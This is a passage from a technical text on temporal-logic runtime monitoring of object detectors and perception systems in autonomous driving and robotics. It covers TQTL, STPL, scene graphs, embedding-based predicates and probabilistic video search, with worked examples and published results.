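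The antecedent is true only for object 1 at frames 1 and 7, where its confidence exceeds 0.7. From frame 1, the requirement covers frames 1 to 6. The detector classifies the object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in five of these frames, but as a pedestrian in frame 4, so the formula is false.

The requirement starting at frame 7 would cover frames 7 to 12, but the recording ends at frame 7, so the monitor checks only one of the six frames and finds no violation. If the engineer had set the first threshold at 0.85, the antecedent would never be true and the whole recording would satisfy the formula vacuously.

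A detector can easily confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian for a moment, so Fainekos and colleagues also give a relaxed formula. In each of the next five frames, the detector must report either the same cyclist or a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. In the patent's formula, the pedestrian also needs a confidence above 0.6. The centre of the box moves 8 pixels right and 6 down per frame, a distance of 10 pixels, so it moves 30 pixels between frames 1 and 4. This is within the 40-pixel limit, so the relaxed formula holds.

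If the same mistake had happened one frame later, the distance would have been exactly 40 pixels and the relaxed formula would have been false. The distance is measured from the stored frame x, so a mistake is more likely to make the formula false when it happens late or the object is moving fast.

### Numbers instead of true or false

A TQTL formula has a numerical quality value and counts as satisfied if that value is above zero. Comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" follow the scoring rules from the section on merging networks, where "and" is a minimum. "Always" takes the smallest value over all frames, and "there is an object" takes the largest value over the objects in the frame. Classes have no natural distance from one another, so "the class is cyclist" scores plus infinity if true and minus infinity if false.

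At frame 1, the antecedent of the cyclist formula is 0.82 − 0.7 = 0.12. The consequent is minus infinity because the class is wrong at frame 4. The value of the implication is the larger of the negated antecedent and the consequent, which is −0.12. No other frame has a lower value, so the value of the whole formula is also −0.12.

The number measures how far the confidence at frame 1 would have to fall before the requirement no longer applied there. It doesn't measure how badly the detector confused the two classes, although an engineer may expect it to. If the detector had been 0.99 confident at frame 1, the value would be −0.29 for the same mistake at frame 4.

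The relaxed formula has a value of 0.04, the amount by which the pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.6. The distance condition holds by a margin of 10 pixels, but the minimum compares 10 with 0.04 as if they had the same unit. Unless the engineer rescales the distances, the confidences will nearly always determine the result.

A quantitative value helps in a search for failures because a test generator can change a simulated scene step by step to push the value below zero. A true-or-false value wouldn't show whether a change brought the scene closer to a violation.

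### Boxes as sets of points

TQTL can compare the coordinates of boxes, but it can't express how much two boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combined TQTL with the spatial logic S4ᵤ to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL).

In STPL, σ(id) is the set of points in an object's box. An engineer can form the intersection, union or complement of such sets and check whether the result is empty. Other functions give the area of a region, the distance between two objects, and the coordinates of a box's edges and centre. STPL can measure time in seconds as well as frames, and its operators "previous" and "since" refer to earlier times. The same functions can work with three-dimensional boxes from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

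One of their requirements is that the camera's frame rate must be high enough for each car's box to overlap with its own earlier position. Over three frames, the overlap must be at least 10% of the box's area. If the invented cyclist's box is 40 pixels wide and 60 tall, the same test gives these results:

| | After 1 frame | After 2 frames | After 3 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame rate | 72% | 48% | 28% |
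| Half the frame rate | 48% | 12% | none |

The box passes at the original frame rate and fails at half of it.

STPL can also apply "always" and "eventually" to regions. "Spatially always" takes the intersection of an object's boxes over time, and "spatially eventually" takes their union. The order of the operators therefore matters. "In every frame, some point lies in the box" is true of the cyclist for the whole recording. "Some single point lies in the box in every frame" is true for frames 1 to 4, whose boxes share an area of 16 by 42 pixels, but false for the whole recording.

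With these operations, an engineer can require that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. The engineer can also require that if the detector reports an object with high confidence away from the edges of the image and loses it in the next frame, another object is hiding it. The formula checks this by testing whether the two objects' boxes intersect.

The cyclist requirement looks slightly different in STPL:

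□ ∀id@x.( C(id) = cyclist ∧ P(id) > 0.7 → □( F − x ≤ 5 → ∃id₂.( id₂ = id ∧ C(id₂) = cyclist ∧ P(id₂) > 0.6 ) ) )

F is the number of the current frame. Since the formula binds id at frame x, C(id) always means the object's class at that frame. Referring to the same object in the current frame requires a second variable, id₂.

If the cyclist leaves the picture within five frames, whether the formula is true can depend on the quantifier. With "there is an id₂", the formula is false because the current frame contains no such object. With "for all id₂, if id₂ = id, then ...", the cyclist's absence doesn't make it false.

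Negation can similarly give unexpected results. If a formula chooses an object without storing the frame, and the object is missing from a later frame, every comparison about it is false in that later frame. "P(id) > 0.6" and "P(id) ≤ 0.6" are then both false, so writing "not (P(id) ≤ 0.6)" instead of "P(id) > 0.6" changes the result from false to true.

Unlike TQTL formulas, STPL formulas evaluate only to true or false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave a quantitative version to future work and suggest it could help generate tests or train networks.

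### What monitoring costs

Evaluating an arbitrary STPL formula on a recording is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Nobody knows a fast method for all of these problems. TQTL and STPL both take their stored time variables from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, which already has this difficulty. If a formula stores many time values and compares them freely, the monitor has to check combinations of frames.

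Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore focus on formulas they call "almost arbitrarily nested". In these formulas, the part that follows a stored frame may not use any time or object variables from outside that part. The TQTL version of the cyclist formula breaks this rule because it uses x and id after storing y. The STPL version stores only one frame and follows the rule.

For such formulas without operations on boxes, the running time grows at most in proportion to

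mᵏ · v · L · n²,

where m is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of nested object variables, v the number of stored frame variables, L the length of the formula and n the number of frames. This is polynomial in the length of the recording, but the exponent k makes nested object variables costly. With 20 objects per frame and three variables, the monitor may have to try 8,000 combinations.

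Measured times roughly follow this formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the requirement about vanishing objects, which has three nested object variables, on 25 frames of artificial data. This took 0.06 seconds with at most 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40, an increase by a factor of about 330. The formula allows a factor of up to 512.

Operations on boxes require extra computation, and the amount depends on how the monitor stores regions. The intersection of two upright rectangles is another upright rectangle, but their union usually isn't. If the monitor stores each region as a list of rectangles, the list can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Quadtrees avoid this by dividing the image into quarters, and those into smaller quarters, down to a fixed resolution. The time is then polynomial, although a fine resolution adds a large factor.

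Some formulas remain tractable even with lists. If the only temporal operation on regions is "spatially always", the running time grows linearly with the number of frames at any nesting depth. If "spatially eventually" is nested l times, the running time can grow as the number of frames to the power l + 1.

The published STPL monitor works on complete recordings. In one of its slowest tests, it took about 64 seconds to check a formula that compares whole boxes for equality over 200 frames, or eight seconds of video at 25 frames per second. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for use while driving, which supports TQTL with added spatial operators. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider such online monitoring practical for requirements that cover a short, bounded time.

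### When the tracker loses an object

Both logics assume that the tracker gives each object one number and never changes it. Suppose the tracker renumbers the cyclist from object 1 to object 3 at frame 3. The cyclist formula still refers to object 1, which is now missing, so the formula is violated even if the detector classified the cyclist correctly throughout. If the detector instead loses the cyclist and the tracker gives the number 1 to another cyclist nearby, the formula stays true despite the missed detection.

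Such errors appear in the six frames Hekmatnejad and colleagues use to explain STPL, which come from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They assigned the object numbers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. In the first frame, object 3 is a pedestrian whose box spans horizontal pixels 522 to 632. In the second, 0.04 seconds later, object 3 is a pedestrian whose box spans pixels 877 to 972, near object 4's earlier position. If the frame-rate requirement applied to pedestrians as well as cars, it would fail here because of the numbering, whatever the camera's frame rate.

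Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest doing without identity numbers by having the formula treat two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This isn't equivalent to using numbers, and it requires a high enough frame rate, as the table of overlaps shows. It also can't be used unchanged for the cyclist requirement, because a formula that follows an object only while its class stays the same can never find a frame in which the class changed. The engineer would have to drop the condition on the class and accept that a pedestrian who walks past the cyclist may count as the same object.

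A requirement like "every box lies inside the image" needs no tracking, because it concerns each frame separately.

### Searching for patterns and relations

An engineer may want to find all the moments in a large recording that match a description, rather than decide whether the whole recording satisfies a requirement. Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, extend a language they introduced in 2023 for this purpose. Ordinary regular expressions describe patterns of letters in a text. In a spatial regular expression, statements about individual frames take the place of letters. These statements can use the same set operations on boxes as STPL, and the engineer joins them with "followed by", "or" and "repeated any number of times".

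For example, the query "cyclist, then pedestrian, then cyclist" matches frames 3 to 5 of the invented recording. The query "a car in at least three consecutive frames" is written as three car frames followed by any number of others.

The query matches any car, so three different cars in three consecutive frames also satisfy it. The 2024 version lets the engineer name an object and refer to it several times, but only within a single frame. These expressions therefore don't depend on identity numbers, but they can't express that a particular cyclist keeps its class from frame to frame.

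In return, the search is fast, because the tool can translate a query into an ordinary regular expression and use existing search libraries, which read the frames in order and track only how much of the pattern they have matched. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the 2023 version clearly less expressive than STPL. They propose first using a spatial regular expression to find the relevant parts of a large dataset, then checking only those parts with the slower STPL monitor.

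A scene graph describes a frame by the relations between objects rather than by their bounding boxes. Its nodes are objects and lanes, and its edges are relations such as "is in", "is near" or "is to the left of". *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) calls scene graphs the predominant model of driving environments. An engineer can use a statement about the graph, such as "some car is in our lane and near us", as a predicate and combine it with the usual temporal operators.

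Such a predicate is easier to read than the equivalent formula about pixels. But the program that builds the graph defines "near", so a change to that program can alter the requirement without changing the formula. In STPL, the engineer writes the distance into the formula, where a reviewer can question it.

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* simplifies the graph further, to a grid that records only compass-direction relations among vehicles, lanes and objects. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses scene graphs to monitor spatial properties, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) uses them to extract driving scenarios from recorded data.

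### Reference images as predicates

All these languages need a detector for every kind of object or relation in the formula. A robot that must not drop what it is holding would need one network to recognise "holding" and perhaps another for "dropping". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace these detectors with reference images. A pretrained encoder such as CLIP turns each camera image into an embedding. The predicate is true if the current embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image:

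min d(z, z_g) ≤ ε,

where z is the current embedding, z_g ranges over the embeddings of the reference images, d is a distance and ε is the threshold. Mangal and colleagues also compared embeddings, but they described each concept in words and compared it with other concepts.

In one example, a robot's gripper must never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The threshold minus each distance is about 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02. "Always" takes the smallest value, −0.02, so the monitor reports a violation at the last frame, where the gripper has in fact closed on the object.

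| Language | What a predicate examines | Can it follow one object over time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQTL | Class, confidence and position of detected objects | Yes, by identity number | A number |
| STPL | The same, plus overlap and area of boxes | Yes, by identity number | True or false |
| Spatial regular expressions | Detected objects and boxes within one frame | No | Matching parts of the recording |
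| Embedding Temporal Logic | Similarity of an image to reference images | No | A number |

The embedding describes a whole image, so the predicate doesn't depend on a tracker, but it also can't easily distinguish between two similar objects in view. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the predicates are hard to interpret and work only if the encoder clearly separates the relevant situations.

After every frame, the monitor re-evaluates the formula on the frames so far and raises an alert if the value is negative. A negative value is final for "always", but for "eventually" the value stays negative until the robot reaches its goal, so an alert may mean only that the robot hasn't reached it yet.

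The threshold largely determines what the predicate means. Kapoor and colleagues propose two ways to choose it from labelled recordings: balancing missed detections against false ones, or limiting missed detections with conformal prediction. For conformal prediction, the engineer notes the largest distance in each recording among the frames where the situation occurs. With 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these distances. If a new recording comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 90% probability that the predicate will be true in every frame where the situation occurs.

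Kapoor and colleagues recommend this second threshold for safety, because missing an event is often worse than a false alarm. But whether it makes the monitor more cautious depends on where the predicate appears in the formula, as with the simplified detectors in the previous section. A larger threshold makes "near" true more often, which causes more alarms for "never come near the obstacle", but it also makes "ungrasped" true more often, which causes fewer alarms for "the object always stays ungrasped". With a threshold of 0.43 instead of 0.409, the monitor would have raised no alarm when the gripper closed.

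## What have monitors of detector outputs found, and what do they miss?

A monitor that has a complete recording usually starts at the last frame and works backwards. The formula "p until q" is true in a frame if q is true there, or if p is true there and "p until q" is true in the next frame. For example, the monitor can check "a sign is in view until the car brakes" on the six-frame stop-sign recording from the previous section. The formula is false in frame 5, the last one, because the car isn't braking. It is true in frames 4, 3 and 2 because the car is braking, and in frame 1 because a sign is in view and the formula is true in frame 2. It is false in frame 0, which has neither a sign nor braking. At each step, the monitor uses only its results for the current frame and the next one.

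If a formula stores a frame number, the STPL monitor built by Hekmatnejad and colleagues repeats its backward pass for every frame that the formula could store, so the running time grows with the square of the recording's length. The formula that compares whole boxes took 16 seconds for 100 frames and 64 seconds for 200. The requirement that every box lie inside the image stores no frame number and took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames.

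### Monitoring while the car drives

Because a monitor in a moving car can't start at the end, PerceMon, the online monitor that Balakrishnan and colleagues built, keeps a queue of recent frames and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The length of the queue depends on how many earlier and later frames the formula refers to. The cyclist requirement from the previous section covers the five frames after a detection, so at 25 frames per second the full verdict comes 0.2 seconds after the detection. If a formula refers only to the current and previous frames, PerceMon gives a verdict immediately. It can't evaluate a formula like "eventually the car stops" unless the formula has a time limit, because no finite queue would be long enough.

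Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO and the tracker SORT. In one scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They monitored two requirements:

- If the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, it must have reported the same object in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
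- The box of each object must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

| Average number of objects | Time per frame, confidence requirement | Time per frame, overlap requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 25 frames per second, the monitor has 40 milliseconds per frame, so these times are negligible. However, they grew by factors of 39 and 27 when the number of objects rose from 5 to 10. Each formula has two object variables, so doubling the objects should only about quadruple the number of combinations, and the paper doesn't explain the steeper increase. It also reports only running times, not how often YOLO or SORT violated the requirements.

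The overlap formula, as printed, has an error that would hide most violations. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it is the same object as the one in the current frame, their boxes overlap. Any different object satisfies this condition because the "if" part is false. A previous frame with two or more objects always contains a different object, so the requirement can't fail in that case. The formula should use "for every object" instead of "some object".

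### What consistency checks found

Like the cyclist requirement, both PerceMon requirements can be checked without ground truth, meaning correct labels from people or a simulator. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), also led by Balakrishnan, used TQTL formulas to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet without labels. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he was a doctoral student, both detectors violated basic consistency conditions on raw driving video, most often because they failed to detect an object. A check without labels can find such a failure only if the detector reports the object in some other frame.

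Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran many of their STPL requirements on SqueezeDet's output for the six KITTI frames from the previous section. The detector's confidence in a cyclist fell from 0.75 to 0.57 within one frame, although one requirement allowed a drop of at most 10% over two seconds. One frame later, the detector classified the cyclist as a pedestrian, which violates the requirement that an object keep its class.

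In the same data, object numbers partly hide a failure. In frame 4, SqueezeDet loses the cyclist, who was object 2, and the number 2 passes to a pedestrian who was object 3 in frame 3. Object 2 therefore exists in all six frames, so a rule that objects must not vanish holds for object 2 and fails for object 3. An engineer who looked into the alarm would start with the pedestrian, whom the detector still reports, instead of the cyclist it lost.

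Another requirement held only because of its threshold. If a pedestrian is detected with a confidence above 0.8, its confidence must stay above 0.7 for a second and its box must not overlap with others. The highest pedestrian confidence in the six frames is exactly 0.80, so the requirement never applied. With a threshold of 0.79, it would have failed because object 2 is classified as a pedestrian in frame 4 and a cyclist in frame 5.

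Hekmatnejad and colleagues also treated a dataset's labels as a detector's output. They applied their requirement about hidden objects to the 21 labelled sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark and found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of them. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor took less than two seconds to find three such frames. In each case, a car's label changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" between one frame and the next. A human needs to check these reports, because the formula covers only labelled objects that could hide the car, and an unlabelled wall or tree could hide it too.

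One check on nuScenes, a dataset with both camera and lidar recordings, required that any car driving towards the vehicle also exist in the previous frame. It found a car that was missing from one annotated lidar frame but present in the next. The camera image for the first frame shows the car, but the lidar returned no points from it, so the annotations omit it. The check can reveal a missed car only after the car appears in a later frame. If the lidar had kept missing this one, the data would have contained no car to which the requirement could apply.

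None of these case studies compares a detector's output with the truth, because Hekmatnejad and colleagues used either detections or labels but never both together. Most of their requirements also rely on the explicit assumption that the "object detector always detects objects."

### Driving rules checked in a simulator

Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, monitored three of the top systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. Each frame is represented as a scene graph, and the engineer builds predicates by following its edges. To evaluate "a stop sign applies to our lane", the monitor selects all the stop signs, follows their edges to the lanes they control, and checks whether the car is in one of those lanes. Existing software translates each temporal formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of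 states. The monitor only updates the current state when a frame arrives, so it doesn't need a queue of frames.

The project's code repository, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, lists the violations for nine requirements. Three of these have three versions each, with different time limits or speeds, which makes 15 versions in total.

| Requirement | Interfuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
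| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Outside junctions, do not occupy more than one lane for over 15 seconds | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Stop before passing a new stop signal | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| All 15 versions together | 72 | 51 | 65 |
| Versions violated at least once | 11 | 9 | 12 |

Toledo and colleagues report that, on average, each system violated 71% of the properties in at least one test, which is the average of the 73%, 60% and 80% in the last row. If each of the nine requirements is counted once, the systems violated seven, seven and eight, or 81% on average. The totals of 72, 51 and 65 count some incidents more than once, because a car that occupies two lanes for over 15 seconds also breaks the 5-second and 10-second limits.

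The repository's scene graphs come from the simulator. CARLA probably produced them from its own record of the scene. If so, these are checks against ground truth, and the violations are faults in the driving. In a real car, a perception system would have to build the graph from sensor data. If it missed a stop sign, the sign would not be in the graph, so the third requirement in the table would not apply. *Scene Flow Specifications* extends the approach to richer properties over time.

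### How a missed pedestrian satisfies the rule

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and a car drives towards her without braking. The rule requires the car to brake whenever its detector reports a pedestrian within 20 metres with a confidence above 0.7. The table gives the confidence of four invented detectors on this drive, with a dash where a detector reports nothing.

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
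|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian | 30 m | 24 m | 18 m | 12 m | 6 m |
| Detector A | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Detector B | – | – | – | – | – |
| Detector C | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |
| Detector D | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The car behaves equally badly in all four cases, but the monitor reports a violation only with the best detector, A, from frame 2 onwards. With the other three, no detection meets the rule's conditions, so the rule holds vacuously.

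In TQTL, the numerical value of a statement about all objects is the smallest value over the objects in the frame, or plus infinity if there are none. An engineer who ranked the detectors by this value would therefore choose B, which never detects anything.

The next table adds three possible remedies. For the last row, we assume that the confidence values are accurate probabilities and that errors in different frames are independent.

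| Check | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for every detected pedestrian within 20 metres | violated | holds | holds | holds |
| A pedestrian reported above 0.8 stays above 0.7 in the next frame | holds | holds | violated | holds |
| Every object that lidar finds within 20 metres has a camera detection above 0.7 | holds | violated | violated | violated |
| Probability of a pedestrian within 20 metres in frames 2 to 4 | above 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

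### Persistence rules and second sensors

Only detector C violates the persistence rule in the second row, because it loses a pedestrian it had already found. A violation doesn't show which frame is wrong, because the detector may have missed a real pedestrian in frame 1 or mistaken a shadow for one in frame 0. The rule also raises false alarms when a pedestrian leaves the picture or walks behind a van. PerceMon's version reduces these by ignoring objects near the edges of the image, and STPL can make an exception for hidden objects. But each exception adds cases in which the detector can lose a pedestrian without triggering an alarm.

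A second sensor can expose detectors that never find the pedestrian. In the example, lidar detects an object at 18 metres where the camera has no confident detection. But lidar can fail too, as it did with the car in nuScenes. In another nuScenes scene, the data include a box for a hidden car, with no lidar points inside it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that an engineer may want this, since a tracker should keep tracking a car that is briefly out of sight. A disagreement between two sensors therefore doesn't show by itself which one is right.

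*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses this problem with diagnostic graphs, which record the results of consistency tests and which parts of the system could have caused each failure. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, but lidar and radar agree, then the camera must be the faulty sensor, assuming at most one is faulty. But if lidar and radar both miss a pedestrian that the camera correctly detects, the same reasoning wrongly identifies the camera as faulty. Antonante and colleagues provide deterministic, probabilistic and learned algorithms for finding the fault. Hekmatnejad and colleagues caution that an earlier system of this kind depends heavily on a correct model of how the parts relate.

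### Keeping the detector's confidence

A threshold of 0.7 discards everything that detector D reports, because all of its scores are lower. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps such scores when it searches long videos for scenes matching a temporal formula.

They first calibrate the detector, which means converting its confidence into an estimate of how often it is right. Scores below a lower threshold become 0, scores above an upper one become 1, and a fitted S-shaped curve converts those in between. For each frame, the system then creates one state for every combination of the formula's propositions. If the calibrated scores are 0.9 for "school zone sign" and 0.6 for "children", the four states have these probabilities:

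- both: 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54
- only the sign: 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36
- only children: 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06
- neither: 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04

The system links the states of successive frames into a probabilistic automaton, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that a path through it satisfies the formula. With detector D's scores, the probability that there is no pedestrian in any of frames 2, 3 and 4 is 0.6 · 0.55 · 0.5 = 0.165, so the formula holds with probability 1 − 0.165 ≈ 0.84.

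The multiplication assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are independent. In the automaton, the probability of entering a state does not depend on the previous state. But successive video frames are nearly identical, and if the detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. If all three frames show the same poster, they provide little more evidence than one frame, and 0.84 is far too high.

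The method also can't recover objects the detector missed. Detector B gives the pedestrian no score, so the automaton contains no state with a pedestrian. The same would happen with detector D if the lower threshold were 0.55. As printed, the paper's rule for selecting frames makes this worse. It keeps a frame only if every proposition has a score above 0, which would remove every frame in which the detector missed one of the objects. The paper's example includes a frame with children but no sign, so the implementation probably works differently.

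Choi and colleagues compared the retrieved frames with ground-truth labels from two driving datasets. They report the F1 score, which is 1 when the system retrieves every correct frame and no others.

| Detector | Waymo, "A until B" | Waymo, "A and B until C" | nuScenes, "A until B" | nuScenes, "A and B until C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smallest) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8x (largest) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
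| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The temporal logic is the same in every row, so the large differences come from the detectors. On artificial videos made from photographs, CLIP scored 0.12 when two objects had to appear in the same frame, compared with 0.85 for Mask R-CNN. This suggests that vision-language models may be unreliable for predicates about several objects.

Given the same detections, temporal logic achieved F1 scores 9 to 15% higher than GPT-4's, and it remained accurate on videos of up to 40 minutes. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the gap may have closed. The F1 score measures only whether the system finds the right frames. It doesn't test whether 84% of the scenes with a reported probability of 0.84 match the formula, which matters more for safety.

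Two successors use the automaton to answer questions about long videos. *NeuS-QA* (2025) labels the video frame by frame and re-evaluates the formula whenever a new frame seems relevant. *RT-NeuS* (2026) gives each state a window of consecutive frames, then passes the segment that satisfies the formula to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. Windows might help with events like "man falling from a horse", which Choi and colleagues say their method can't recognise from single frames.

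The formulas need to be checked as carefully as the detectors. *RT-NeuS* gives the formula "(eventually he finds them and eventually he strips them) until he uses them" for a man who finds branches, strips their bark and then uses them. Under the usual meaning of "until", this formula is true if he is using branches in the first window, even if he never finds or strips any.

### Error rates from labelled data

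Labels let engineers count missed objects directly. A confusion matrix records how often a detector reports each class when each class is actually present. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) combines these rates with a model of the controller to build a Markov chain, in which each move between states has a fixed probability. The chain gives the probability that a car satisfies a temporal formula about the true scene. For a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement, the paper shows how this probability changes with the detector's precision (the share of its reports that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it finds).

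In the invented drive, detector B would have a recall of zero, so this method would predict that the car never brakes for the pedestrian. Recall usually depends on distance, and an average over all distances can hide many missed pedestrians at the range where the car has to brake. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray) therefore uses confusion matrices that take distance into account. It also proposes a version that scores the detector on propositions, such as "there is a pedestrian", instead of on objects. For example, a controller that brakes for any pedestrian needs only one correct detection in a group of five.

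These probabilities again depend on how errors repeat across frames, which the confusion matrix does not show. If a detector misses pedestrians 10% of the time and its errors are independent across frames, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in three successive frames is 0.1%. If it instead misses the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame, for example because they wear dark coats, the probability is 10%.

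### A verdict on one run

All these methods run the detector once per frame and then evaluate the formula on a short list of results. A larger network therefore takes more computation to run, but evaluating the formula takes no more. PerceMon could combine YOLO with a tracker and still finish in under a millisecond per frame. A verifier would need to encode every neuron of the detector, the selection of its boxes and the tracker's calculations, then repeat that encoding for each frame the formula refers to.

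However, the monitor's verdict covers only the recording, whereas a verifier would also cover the same scene with a slightly lower sun if such images lay inside the input region. An engineer can extend the monitor's verdict to other drives only statistically. As with the stop-sign photographs in the section on guarantees, 1,000 randomly chosen drives without a violation would put the share of drives with a violation below about 0.3%, provided that conditions stay the same. This bound applies to violations of the formula, not to failures to brake for pedestrians, so a car with detector B would still pass all 1,000 drives.
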